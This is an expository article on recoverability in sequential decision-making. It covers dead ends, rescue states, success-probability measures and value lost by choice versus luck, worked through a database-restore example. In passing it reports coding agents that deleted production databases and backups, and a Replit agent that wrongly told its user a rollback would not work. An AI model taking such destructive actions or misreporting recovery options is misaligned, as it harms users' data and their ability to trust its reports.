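# Binary and graded definitions of recoverability in sequential decision-making

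## What does it mean for an agent to be able to recover?

Recoverability is about whether an agent that acts in steps can still reach its goal after a mistake or bad luck. The standard planning model once assumed that it always could. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, objected that this assumption leaves out cases such as a rover on Mars, a robot in a building with staircases, and an aircraft that may crash if it flies into a storm. In medicine, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, studied intensive care patients with sepsis and looked for conditions from which a patient would die whatever treatments followed. Many recent agents are language models that use software tools, and they put files, bookings and payments at risk.

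People may call a situation "unrecoverable" when an agent is permanently stuck, when it has only a slim chance of recovering, or when recovery would just take more effort than it would have an hour earlier. Anyone who wants to count recoveries or compare how well two agents recover has to say which meaning they intend. Binary definitions classify situations as recoverable or unrecoverable, while graded definitions measure the remaining chance of recovery or the value the agent can still obtain. Both kinds use the same model of an agent whose actions have random outcomes.

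### States, actions and chance

The model is the Markov decision process (MDP). In the goal-directed form that Kolobov and colleagues use, an MDP has a set of states (the situations that can occur), a set of actions, and a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability that action $a$, taken in state $s$, leads to state $s'$. Some states are goals, and a run succeeds if it reaches one. Goals are absorbing, meaning that an agent that enters one stays there. Actions may also have costs. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state are assumed to depend only on the current state and action.

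As a first example, *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses the children's board game First Orchard to introduce Storm, a program that computes probabilities in sequential decision models. The players throw a die whose faces show four kinds of fruit, a basket and a raven. A fruit face lets them pick that fruit, the basket lets them pick any fruit, and the raven face moves a raven one step closer. They win if they clear the trees before the raven arrives. A state records the fruit left on each tree, the raven's distance and the current throw, and the full game has around 22,500 states. Chance determines nearly everything, since the players have a choice only when they throw the basket.

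A policy is a rule, possibly random, that an agent uses to choose its next action. "When the basket comes up, pick from the fullest tree" is a policy for First Orchard. Once a policy is fixed, the outcome depends only on chance, so the probability of winning is a definite number.

A Markov policy uses only the current state, while a general policy may use the whole history of the run (Ding, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*). In an ordinary MDP, some Markov policy is already optimal, so using the history gives no advantage. The history matters when the agent cannot see the full state, a setting called a partially observable MDP. Language-model agents are usually in this setting, because they choose actions from a transcript of what they have done and seen, and much of the computer they act on is hidden from them. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues,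 2026) therefore uses the history in place of the state. This history consists of the task and every action and observation so far, and is tracked along with the number of steps the agent has left. The step count matters because an agent is more likely to complete a half-finished repair with fifty steps left than with two.

### The best chance from a state

Take a policy $\pi$ and a state $s$. The success probability under the policy, $P^\pi(s)$, is the chance that an agent following $\pi$ from $s$ ever reaches the goal. Kolobov and colleagues write it as a sum: the probability of first reaching the goal at step 1, plus the probability of first reaching it at step 2, and so on. The maximum success probability is what the best policy achieves:

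$$P^*(s) = \max_\pi P^\pi(s).$$

A state with $P^*(s) = 0$ is a dead end, because no policy whatever reaches the goal from it.

It helps to have the same quantity for a single action. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best chance of success after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, supposing that it plays perfectly from then on:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,P^*(s'), \qquad P^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

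Since $P^*$ is 1 at a goal and 0 where a run has ended in failure, one can calculate it for other states by working backwards from these. Loops can make this fail. If the only action in a state leads straight back to that state, the equation reduces to $P^*(s) = P^*(s)$, which any number satisfies. The true value is 0, because the agent circles forever. The algorithm of Kolobov and colleagues therefore includes an extra step to find and remove such traps.

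In reinforcement learning, $Q^*$ usually means the largest expected total reward after an action. This matches the definition used here if the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. With discounting, a late success counts for less than an early one, and the value is no longer a probability. Fatemi and colleagues instead use a reward of −1 for a bad ending and 0 otherwise, so their action values run from −1 to 0. Adding 1 gives what they call the "maximum hope of a positive outcome". If every run ends either well or badly, that sum is the $Q^*$ defined here.

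$P^*$ ignores cost. Kolobov and colleagues describe someone who remembers, on the day of a concert in another city, that they have an expensive ticket for it. A business jet would almost certainly get them there. A regular airline with a layover is far cheaper, but they may well miss the connection. The policy that maximises the chance of hearing the band is to hire the jet, but a sensible person would take the airline, because missing the concert costs them only the price of the ticket. An action with a low $Q^*$ is therefore not necessarily foolish.

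### An agent restores a database

Suppose an agent must restore a database from a backup. It begins in a state called Start, and the goal is a state called Restored. It can use a careful method or a quick one.

| State | Action | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Start | careful restore | Restored with probability 0.9, Lost with 0.1 |
| Start | quick restore | Restored with probability 0.5, Damaged with 0.4, Lost with 0.1 |
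| Damaged | repair (one attempt only) | Restored with probability 0.05, Lost with 0.95 |
| Lost | anything | never Restored; the run fails after several more steps |

Working backwards, $P^*(\text{Lost}) = 0$. In Damaged the best the agent can do is to try the repair, so $P^*(\text{Damaged}) = 0.05$. The quick restore then has

$$Q^*(\text{Start},\text{quick}) = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.52,$$

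and the careful restore has $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. The larger of the two is the value of the state, so $P^*(\text{Start}) = 0.9$. Of the 0.52, only 0.02 comes from the possibility of repairing the damage. Nearly all the merit of the quick restore lies in its working the first time.

A run can be lost long before it fails. The agent can go on listing directories and trying commands for several steps, and to an onlooker it would appear hard at work. Fatemi and colleagues included the same delay in a toy navigation task called Life-Gate. An agent that strays into the task's dead-end region may take a random number of steps before it reaches a "death gate". It has to choose an action at each step, but none of these choices affects how the run ends.

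### Is Damaged recoverable?

Start seems recoverable on any reading, and Lost on none. Damaged is harder to classify. Success is still possible from there, since the best agent's chance is 0.05 rather than 0, but it is unlikely, because even that agent fails 19 times in 20. An agent that began with a best chance of 0.9 has also lost 0.85 of it by the time it reaches Damaged.

The amount lost also depends on more than the current state, because it compares $P^*$ at two points of a run. If the backup had been in such poor condition that the best chance at Start was 0.06, an agent arriving in Damaged would have lost 0.01. Damaged would be the same state with the same $P^*$, but hardly anyone would say that the quick restore had ruined the task.

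Researchers who verify probabilistic systems have long distinguished yes-or-no questions from questions of degree. *Qualitative Logics and Equivalences for Probabilistic Systems* (2009) calls a question qualitative if it asks whether a property holds with probability 0 or 1, and quantitative if it asks for the probability itself. Qualitative questions generally take less computation, so researchers often answer them before calculating probabilities. But a purely qualitative test cannot distinguish Start from Damaged, because their best chances, 0.9 and 0.05, both lie strictly between 0 and 1. A threshold can also turn a probability into a yes-or-no answer. Volk and colleagues describe the classical task of a model checker as deciding whether a probability lies above or below a given threshold. The answer then depends on the threshold chosen, since Damaged passes at 0.01 and fails at 0.1.

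### The best possible agent and this agent

So far we have assumed a perfect agent. A hasty agent might instead always take the quick restore and, if it lands in Damaged, declare the data gone and stop. Its probability of success from Start is 0.5, while the maximum is 0.9. From Damaged, its probability is 0, while the maximum is 0.05. For this agent, Damaged is as hopeless as Lost, although another agent could sometimes recover from Damaged.

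Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, calls a state a dead end for a policy $\pi$ if $\pi$ has no chance of reaching the goal from it, and simply a dead end if no policy has any chance. Damaged is a dead end only for the hasty agent, while Lost is a dead end for every policy.

Whether recoverability is defined for the best possible agent or for a particular one is a separate choice from whether it is a yes-or-no verdict or a probability, though people easily confuse the two choices. The prefix value of Shen and colleagues is the probability that a particular agent succeeds if it continues from a given point in a run with its remaining budget. They deliberately made it relative to the policy and the budget because they want to know when a controller should stop that agent and restart it, and a recovery that only a better agent could carry out doesn't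 help such a controller.

Because $P^*$ is a maximum over all policies, $P^\pi(s)$ can never exceed $P^*(s)$. A single success from a state, by any agent, therefore proves that the state is not a dead end. Even many failures by one agent are much weaker evidence that the state is a dead end, because a different policy might succeed.

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) saved the situation just after each of 129 errors by language-model agents. They showed that 57 of these errors were correctable by carrying out a sequence of permitted actions that fixed each one. They then had ten or twelve models resume from each saved point under four levels of help, which makes 40 or 48 attempts per error. Every attempt failed on 12 of the 57 correctable errors.

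The models are not necessarily to blame for all 12. Dokme and colleagues note that a working fix shows that a correction exists, but the agent may still lack the information to find it. Suppose Damaged leaves twenty copies of the backup, only one of them intact, and the system allows one try. An agent that knows which copy is good always succeeds, while one that has no way to find out must guess and succeeds one time in twenty. The best chance of recovery is therefore 1 if "the best possible agent" may use knowledge that the real agent cannot get, and 0.05 if it may not. In the table's database example, by contrast, the 0.05 is due to chance, and no amount of knowledge would improve it.

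Whether an agent can recover depends just as much on which actions are permitted. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, in about nine seconds, along with the backups stored on the same volume. The agent had called an interface at the hosting company, Railway, that deleted data immediately. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives Railway's account that the call had no undo and made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen. But Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and it restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive stepping in.

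After the agent deleted the database, it apparently could not recover it with the commands it had, but Railway's staff clearly could with the actions open to them. If asking the hosting company for help counts as an action, the agent itself had a good chance of recovering it. $P^*$ therefore has no definite value until the set of available actions is specified. It also depends on the environment, which can change. Railway has since changed the interface so that every deletion waits 48 hours and can be undone, so the same call today leads to a state with a much higher $P^*$.

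An agent can be wrong about whether it can recover. In July 2025, an agent of the coding platform Replit deleted a live database holding records on more than 1,200 executives. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, and that Lemkin then recovered the data by hand. Such a mistaken belief can still affect the outcome, because an agent that believes a state is unrecoverable and gives up has a success probability of 0 there, however high $P^*$ is.

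## When is a state dead, and how can that be proved?

The Replit agent wrongly told its user that a rollback would not work. With a complete model of an environment, a short search can determine whether any policy could still succeed, so nobody has to rely on an agent's opinion. The search needs a precise definition of a dead end, but planning and reinforcement learning define the term differently, and the two definitions agree only under a condition that is easy to overlook.

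### Two definitions of a dead end

The definition used so far, $P^*(s) = 0$, comes from planning, where Kolobov and colleagues call a state a dead end if the agent cannot reach the goal from it.

Reinforcement learning instead defines a dead end by the bad outcome that follows it. In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) describe a dead end as a state after which an agent can keep acting but will reach an undesired terminal state whatever it chooses. They wanted to cap how often an exploring agent picks actions that lead to dead ends. In the later work on sepsis, Fatemi and colleagues define a dead end as a state from which a negative outcome follows with probability 1, possibly many steps later, regardless of future treatments.

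Both definitions classify Lost as a dead end in the database example, since $P^* = 0$ there and every course of action ends in failure. Neither classifies Damaged as a dead end, because the repair sometimes works. The definitions differ slightly in how they label the final failure, which Fatemi and colleagues treat as an outcome rather than a dead end, although its $P^*$ is also 0.

If every policy is certain to end in failure, then no policy reaches the goal, so a dead end in the reinforcement-learning sense is also a dead end in the planning sense. The converse can be false because a run might never end. Suppose we add a state called Waiting to the example. The agent has asked an archive server for a copy of the data, the server no longer exists, and the agent can keep waiting or give up. It cannot succeed, so $P^*(\text{Waiting}) = 0$ and Waiting is a dead end in the planning sense. But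 an agent that waits forever never reaches a bad ending, so failure is not certain under every policy and Waiting is not a dead end in the reinforcement-learning sense.

Under the rewards that Fatemi and colleagues use, waiting forever earns 0, the same as success, so the "maximum hope of a positive outcome" is 1 even in a state where success is impossible. They require that from every state at least one trajectory with positive probability leads to a terminal state. A state where the agent can wait forever or give up meets this requirement, because giving up ends the run. For the two definitions to agree, every policy must end the run with probability 1, which is a stronger requirement.

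End components have to be ruled out. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) defines an end component as a set of states, each with some of its actions, where none of those actions can take the agent out of the set and the agent can get from any state in the set to any other without leaving it. An agent can therefore stay in an end component forever. The waiting state, together with the action of waiting, is the smallest possible example. If a finite model has no end components among its non-terminal states, every run ends with probability 1 and the two definitions agree on all of those states.

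A step limit has the same effect. If the state includes the number of steps left, an agent that keeps waiting runs out of steps and fails. In *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) similarly point out that when every action uses up part of a budget, the remaining budget always falls, so no run can return to an earlier state.

### Rescue states

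Fatemi and colleagues pair dead ends with rescue states, from which a positive outcome is reachable with probability 1. In the notation used here, a rescue state has $P^*(s) = 1$. Every policy fails from a dead end, but a rescue state needs only one policy that is sure to succeed, so an agent that follows a different policy may still fail.

*Discovering hidden structure in factored MDPs* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) illustrates the difference with a toy problem called GremlinWorld. A gremlin wants to break an aeroplane and stay alive. It can pick up a screwdriver and a wrench and tweak the plane, which always works. It can also pick up a hammer and smack the plane, which breaks it but has a 0.9 probability of setting off the fuel and killing the gremlin. Every state with a living gremlin and an intact plane is a rescue state, because the screwdriver and wrench are always available. But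 even from such a state, using the hammer will probably kill the gremlin, and no action can revive it.

The real mirror image of a dead end is a state from which every policy succeeds. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in their tutorial *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems* (2011), separate the cases by taking both the highest and the lowest probability of reaching the target over all policies:

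| | Probability of success is 0 | Probability of success is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | dead end | rescue state |
| Worst policy | at least one policy never succeeds | every policy succeeds |

Not everyone uses "dead end" for the top-left cell. Hofmann and Geffner (2024), in *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains*, call a state alive if it has a solution and a dead end otherwise. A solution is a policy that reaches the goal with probability 1, so their dead ends are all the states with $P^* < 1$. These would include Start, where the best chance is 0.9. Counts of dead ends from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same definition.

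### Avoidable and unavoidable dead ends

Whether an agent can be sure of avoiding dead ends depends on where it starts. Kolobov and colleagues define a class of problems called SSPADE ("stochastic shortest path MDP with avoidable dead ends"). A problem is in this class if its starting state is known, at least one policy reaches the goal from there with probability 1, and every policy that reaches it with lower probability has infinite expected cost. The starting state is thus a rescue state (or already a goal), and a policy cannot lower its expected cost by risking failure.

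GremlinWorld fits this description. Each action costs 1, and in the model as written a dead gremlin can still pick up tools and hit things, so it accumulates cost forever without reaching the goal. The database example does not fit because its dead end is unavoidable. Even the careful restore leads to Lost one time in ten. Kolobov and colleagues give climbing Mount Everest as another example of an unavoidable dead end, since every plan for the climb carries some risk of death. They also point out that $1 - P^*(s)$ is the smallest probability, over all policies, of reaching a dead end from $s$. At Start, this probability is 0.1.

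Steinmetz and colleagues describe unavoidable dead ends as common in probabilistic planning, for example where actions can fail or resources are limited. Avoidable dead ends also cause a computational problem, because they prevent value iteration, a standard way to find a lowest-cost policy, from converging. Value iteration repeatedly updates the expected cost of every state, and because the true cost of a dead end is infinite, its estimate keeps growing. Leaving out states that the agent cannot reach from the start does not solve this, because a careless policy may still reach a dead end. In 2012 Kolobov and colleagues knew of no way to detect this divergence. They showed that heuristic search handles avoidable dead ends better because it examines only the policies with the lowest current cost estimates. As the estimated cost of a dead end rises, the search stops considering policies that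 lead there.

### Why the probabilities do not matter

Calculating $P^*$ generally requires the transition probabilities, but deciding whether it equals 0 requires only a list of the transitions with a probability above 0.

Suppose first that some path leads from $s$ to the goal. It passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, where $s_0 = s$ and $s_n$ is a goal, and the agent takes action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. Cut out any loops so that the path visits no state twice. A policy that takes $a_i$ whenever it is in $s_i$ will follow the whole path with a probability equal to the product of its transition probabilities. Hence

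$$P^*(s) \ge T(s_0,a_0,s_1) \times T(s_1,a_1,s_2) \times \cdots \times T(s_{n-1},a_{n-1},s_n) > 0.$$

The product may be tiny, but a finite product of positive numbers is positive.

Suppose instead that $P^*(s) > 0$. Then some policy has a positive probability of reaching the goal. This is the sum of the probabilities of all the finite paths by which the policy could reach the goal, so at least one of those paths has positive probability, and every transition on it must be possible.

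So $P^*(s) = 0$ exactly when no path of possible transitions leads from $s$ to a goal. This makes dead ends easy to find in a finite model. Forejt and colleagues describe a search that works backwards from the target:

1. Start with a set $R$ that contains only the goal states.
2. Add every state that has at least one action with a positive chance of leading into $R$.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing. The states still outside $R$ are the dead ends.

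The search has to stop, because there are only finitely many states to add.

In the database example, $R$ begins as {Restored}. The first round adds Start and Damaged, because the careful restore can lead from Start to Restored and the repair can lead from Damaged to Restored. The second round checks Lost, but none of its actions can lead to Restored, Start or Damaged, so $R$ doesn't change and the search ends with Lost outside it. If we include Waiting, it also stays outside.

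We never used the numbers 0.9 and 0.05. The outcome would be the same if the repair worked 99 times in 100 or once in a billion attempts. Damaged would be a dead end only if the repair never worked.

Rescue states also depend only on which transitions are possible, but finding them takes repeated searches. At first, every state is a candidate. Each search grows a set backwards from the goal as before, but accepts an action only if all its possible outcomes are current candidates. Only the states it reaches remain candidates for the next search, and this repeats until no more candidates are removed. In the database example, the first search reaches Start and Damaged but not Lost. The second reaches neither Start nor Damaged, because each of their actions can lead to Lost, which is no longer a candidate. Only Restored is left, so success isn't guaranteed from any state except the goal.

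### Dead ends lead only to dead ends

Suppose that $s$ is a dead end and that some action $a$ can lead from it to a state $s'$. If $s'$ were not a dead end, the agent could take $a$ and then follow the best policy from $s'$, which would give

$$P^*(s) \ge T(s,a,s')\,P^*(s') > 0.$$

But $P^*(s)$ is 0, so $s'$ must be a dead end too. The set of dead ends is therefore closed, meaning that a run that enters it never leaves. The set of rescue states need not be closed, as the example of the gremlin with the hammer shows.

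Closure also makes a claim of deadness easy to check. To prove that every state in a list is dead, it is enough to confirm that the list contains no goal and that no action from a listed state can lead to an unlisted one. If both hold, no path from the list to a goal exists. We can prove that a state is alive by producing one path from it to a goal.

A planner that has explored only part of a problem needs less evidence to show that a state is safe than to show that it is a dead end. *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* (2019), which concerns agents that must act before they finish planning, treats a state as safe as soon as one of its successors is safe. To show that a state is a dead end, the planner must prove that all its successors are dead ends. The paper therefore recommends looking for safe states rather than dead ends.

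Since a run cannot leave the dead set, it can pass from alive to dead at most once. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) uses a similar idea to define when an agent loses its goal. An indicator $R(e)$ equals 1 if the goal is still reachable from environment state $e$, and 0 if it is not. Goal loss occurs at step $t$ if that step changes the indicator from 1 to 0. An agent can succeed at a given time only if no goal loss has occurred by then. The agent may be unable to compute this indicator while it is running, so an analyst with a model of the environment may be able to identify the step at which the goal was lost when the agent could not.

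A proof that a state is dead is a proof about the model. If a run enters a state that the model classes as dead and later reaches the goal, the model is incomplete. A model of the PocketOS deletion would have been incomplete in this way if it had listed only the agent's own commands.

### Very large state spaces

The backward search takes little computation when one can list all the states, but often there are too many. A model with $n$ yes-or-no facts has $2^n$ states. GremlinWorld has five such facts (whether the gremlin is alive, whether the plane is broken, and whether the gremlin has each of three tools), so it has 32 states. A model with fifty facts would have more than a quadrillion.

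Working from the compact description does not remove the difficulty. In *Discovering hidden structure in factored MDPs*, Kolobov and colleagues note that deciding whether a state has any path to the goal is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the description, and no known method solves all such problems in polynomial time. Planning for certain success is harder still. Hofmann and Geffner describe ordinary deterministic planning as PSPACE-hard and their own setting, which has random outcomes, as EXP-hard.

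Ignoring a dead end also wastes computation. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024) gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can never pull them. A box pushed into an unmarked corner is stuck there, but the player can still move and push the other boxes. In one case, a search program expanded two positions from a dead end, explored over 300 more below them, and ran out of its search budget without finding a solution.

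The Sokoban position is what Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2010), in *SixthSense*, call an implicit dead end, where the agent can still act but none of its actions helps. In an explicit dead end, which is far easier to notice, the agent has no available actions. Their program uses the fact that a huge number of dead ends may share one simple explanation. For example, a Mars rover that has flipped upside down cannot complete its task, wherever it is and whichever way its wheels point. They call such an explanation a nogood, meaning a combination of facts that makes every state containing it a dead end.

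SixthSense looks for nogoods by analysing paths that reach the goal. It first drops the probabilities, replacing each random action with several deterministic ones, one for each possible outcome. As the argument above implies, this does not change which states have a path to the goal, and it lets an ordinary planner find paths quickly. The program then works backwards along each path to find a set of facts that is enough to make the path possible. In GremlinWorld, working back through the hammer route gives "the gremlin is alive and has the hammer", and going one step further back gives "the gremlin is alive".

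A nogood can never hold in the same state as one of these sufficient conditions. SixthSense therefore builds a candidate that contradicts about a hundred of them. In this example, the candidate could be "the gremlin is not alive". The candidate might be wrong because SixthSense has not collected every sufficient condition, so the program tests it with a quick check that overestimates what an agent can achieve. If even this check finds no way to the goal, the candidate is a true nogood. Otherwise, the program discards it, although it may have been correct.

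SixthSense never calls a living state dead, but it misses some dead ends. Kolobov and colleagues argue that this is about the best one can expect, since an efficient test for nogoods is unlikely to both avoid false alarms and recognize every nogood. In competition problems with millions of dead ends, a dozen or two nogoods typically covered them. SixthSense cut memory use by as much as 90% and made planners 30–50% faster on large problems.

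Steinmetz and colleagues instead used lower bounds on cost to identify dead ends. For example, a state is a dead end if reaching the goal would take at least four more steps even with perfect luck and the agent has only three left. In their tests on 1,089 problems, heuristic search raised the number solved within the time and memory limits by 9% without information about dead ends, and by 12% with dead-end detection. The extra gain from detection is much smaller than the best results for SixthSense, so its value seems to depend heavily on the problem and the planner.

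### One chance in a million

Under the binary definition, a proof that a state is dead covers every policy, including those of agents not yet built. Two people who use the same model must reach the same verdict, because there is no cut-off to choose. Errors in the model's probabilities don't affect the verdict, as long as the correct ones are set to zero.

This last strength is also the main weakness. Suppose the agent reaches a state from which it must complete six steps in a row, each with a one in ten chance of success, and any failure is final. Its best chance of success is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. The backward search puts this state in $R$, along with a state from which the agent is 99.9999% certain to succeed. An agent that moves from the second state to the first loses almost all of its chance of success, but this does not count as a goal loss.

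## How can recoverability be measured by degree?

Graded measures can distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of success from near-certainty, using either the remaining chance of success or the value the agent has already lost. However, they require the model's probabilities to be accurate. If the repair in the database example worked one time in ten instead of one in twenty, $P^*(\text{Damaged})$ would double.

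### The best remaining chance

The simplest graded measure is $P^*$, the highest possible chance of reaching the goal. A planner can also ignore action costs and look for a policy that achieves this chance. Kolobov and colleagues call this problem MAXPROB. Any goal-directed MDP can be turned into a MAXPROB problem in this way.

Steinmetz and colleagues add two easier versions. In AtLeastProb, the planner has to find a policy whose chance of success is at least $\theta$, or prove that none exists. In ApproxProb, it has to find one whose chance is within $\delta$ of the maximum. One of their examples is a network security test, where the goal is the attacker's and the planner checks whether the attacker can reach a server of customer data with a probability above 0.01.

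Their search algorithms keep a lower and an upper bound on $P^*$ and tighten both. For AtLeastProb, the search can stop as soon as the lower bound reaches $\theta$ or the upper bound drops below it. With this early stopping, the algorithms solved 8% more test problems at $\theta = 0.2$ and 7% more at $\theta = 0.9$.

Loops can keep the upper bound from converging to $P^*$. In the Waiting state, a bound that starts at 1 stays at 1, because waiting leads back to the same state. Merging the states of such a loop into one and keeping only the actions that lead out of it fixes this. For Waiting, this leaves only giving up, and the bound falls to 0. Repeated updates that start from 0 don't have this problem and always converge to $P^*$.

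MAXPROB can partly account for cost through a budget. Suppose the careful restore takes six hours, the quick restore and the repair take an hour each, and the data must be back within three hours. The careful restore can no longer meet the deadline, so $P^*(\text{Start})$ falls from 0.9 to 0.52. In the limited-budget planning that Steinmetz and colleagues study, each state includes the remaining budget, and reaching the goal counts only if the budget has not run out. The limit applies to each run separately, so a run that stays well under budget cannot make up for one that exceeds it.

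### Chance first, cost second

Without a budget, MAXPROB ranks two policies with the same chance of success equally, even if one costs a thousand times as much. Minimising expected cost instead doesn't work when failure has an infinite cost. In the Everest example of Kolobov and colleagues, the climbers assign an infinite cost to their own deaths. Every plan then has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to distinguish a good plan from a terrible one.

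Their infinite-penalty class, iSSPUDE, therefore ranks policies by their chance of reaching the goal and uses the expected cost of the runs that reach it only to break ties. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.9 at a cost of a million beats one that succeeds with probability 0.8999 at a cost of 1. This ranking is reasonable if failure is infinitely bad, but few people would accept it when restoring a database. A finite penalty for failure lets the planner accept a lower chance of success in return for a lower cost, although a large enough penalty leads to the same policies as an infinite one.

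The algorithm for this class has three steps:

1. Calculate $P^*$ for every state.
2. Remove the dead ends, and in every other state keep only the actions whose $Q^*(s,a)$ equals $P^*(s)$.
3. Find the cheapest policy that uses these actions, with the transition probabilities adjusted to describe only runs that succeed.

The adjusted probabilities are

$$T'(s,a,s') = \frac{T(s,a,s')\,P^*(s')}{P^*(s)}.$$

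For example, suppose an action leads with equal probability to state A, where the best chance of success is 0.8, or to state B, where it is 0.2. The best chance before the action is 0.5. Among the runs that succeed, $0.5 \times 0.8 / 0.5 = 80\%$ go through A and 20% through B. If finishing costs 10 from A and 100 from B, the expected cost of a successful run is 28, whereas the plain average is 55.

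Step 2 alone would not produce a good policy. Suppose that at Start the agent can also list the files in the backup, which changes nothing. The best chance afterwards is still 0.9, so this action has the same $Q^*$ as the careful restore, and the agent could list files forever without lowering its best chance. Step 3 rules this out as long as listing files has a positive cost.

The infinite-penalty class also leaves out the cost of failed runs. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) contrasts it with a criterion called minimum cost given maximum probability, which also puts the chance of success first but counts the cost of a failed run up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable. Suppose two policies both succeed nine times in ten, with successful runs that cost 5. A failing run costs 5 before the goal becomes unreachable under one policy and 1,000 under the other. The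 infinite-penalty class rates the policies equal, while the other criterion gives them expected costs of 5 and 104.5, which seems closer to what anyone paying for the runs would want to know. In *Efficient solutions for stochastic shortest path problems with dead ends*, Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux argue more broadly that earlier attempts to combine chance and cost lacked either theoretical robustness or practical efficiency.

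### Value lost by choice and by luck

If an agent takes the quick restore and lands in Damaged, its best chance falls from 0.9 to 0.05. Choosing the quick restore lowered it to 0.52, and the random outcome lowered it the rest of the way.

To separate the two, insert $Q^*(s,a)$ between the state before the action and the state after it:

$$P^*(s) - P^*(s') = \underbrace{\big[P^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)\big]}_{\text{lost by choice}} + \underbrace{\big[Q^*(s,a) - P^*(s')\big]}_{\text{lost by luck}}.$$

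The choice of the quick restore lost $0.9 - 0.52 = 0.38$, and bad luck lost another $0.52 - 0.05 = 0.47$. The same calculation for every outcome at Start gives:

| Action | Next state | Probability | Change in $P^*$ | Due to choice | Due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| careful | Restored | 0.9 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| careful | Lost | 0.1 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.90 |
| quick | Restored | 0.5 | +0.10 | −0.38 | +0.48 |
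| quick | Damaged | 0.4 | −0.85 | −0.38 | −0.47 |
| quick | Lost | 0.1 | −0.90 | −0.38 | −0.52 |

The raw changes in the fourth column don't reliably measure how well the agent chose. The careful agent that ends in Lost has a drop of 0.90, though it did nothing wrong. The agent that takes the quick restore and is lucky has a small gain, though its choice alone was a loss of 0.38. In a deterministic environment each action has only one possible outcome, so the luck column would contain only zeros and a raw drop would measure the choice alone.

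*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) generalizes this split. It treats the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary second player called nature. The agent picks an action, and nature then picks the next state. The paper's opening example is a lottery in which two people choose numbers and one of them wins. Both tickets had the same expected value, so the whole difference between the two people's outcomes comes from nature's moves.

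Their formula applies to rewards and to the values of any fixed policy. With the best policy's values, no discounting, and an outcome $Y$ that is 1 for success and 0 for failure, it becomes

$$Y = P^*(s_0) + \sum_t \big[Q^*(s_t,a_t) - P^*(s_t)\big] + \sum_t \big[P^*(s_{t+1}) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The terms in the first sum are the effects of the agent's choices. They are never positive, because no action can beat the best one. The terms in the second sum come from luck and average to zero over many runs, so the average value lost through the agent's choices equals the gap between the best possible success rate and the agent's own.

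We can check this with the hasty agent, which always takes the quick restore and stops if it lands in Damaged. It loses 0.38 at Start in every run. In the 40% of runs that reach Damaged, it gives up a remaining 0.05 chance of success, which adds 0.02 on average. The total loss is 0.40, which equals the gap between 0.9 and the agent's success rate of 0.5.

The check works because every run ends. The agent that lists files forever never succeeds, even though none of its individual choices causes a loss. If the state includes a step limit, the loss appears at the step where too few steps remain for the careful restore.

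The measured loss also depends on whose values one uses. Measured against its own average, the hasty agent loses nothing by taking the quick restore, because it always takes it. Its value is 0.5 at Start and still 0.5 after it chooses the quick restore, so the fall to 0 in Damaged looks like pure bad luck. This baseline can show that an agent did worse than usual, but not that its usual choice is bad. Shen and colleagues measure value drops in real agent runs using the agent's own average, and they equate a drop with the effect of an action only for deterministic environments.

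Splitting a drop takes more information than measuring it, because $Q^*$ is an average that includes outcomes that did not happen. Pan and Schölkopf note that the transition probabilities are usually unknown, and they train a neural network to approximate them. With a saved copy of the state, one could instead repeat the same action many times and record the outcomes.

### Environments that forgive mistakes

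Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, use value lost to define recoverability for a whole environment. Their agent has no single goal. It collects a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, forever, in an environment that it has to learn about as it goes. Let $V^*(h_t)$ be the best value still available after the history $h_t$, where value is a weighted average of future rewards and so also lies between 0 and 1. The environment is recoverable if

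$$\sup_{\pi}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}\big[V^*(h_t)\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[V^*(h_t)\big]\,\Big| \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The first expectation is for an agent that has acted optimally from the beginning. The second is for an agent that has followed some other policy $\pi$ and switches to optimal play only at step $t$. The supremum over $\pi$ gives the largest gap between the two, which corresponds to the worst possible start. Even after that start, the second expectation must approach the first.

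The database example fails this test. Suppose the agent earns 1 at every step once the data is restored and 0 otherwise. Long after the start, the optimal agent has an expected value of 0.9, while an agent that began with the quick restore and then tried the repair has 0.52. The gap of 0.38 never shrinks, however long the agent continues. It equals the earlier loss by choice, because both expectations average over luck.

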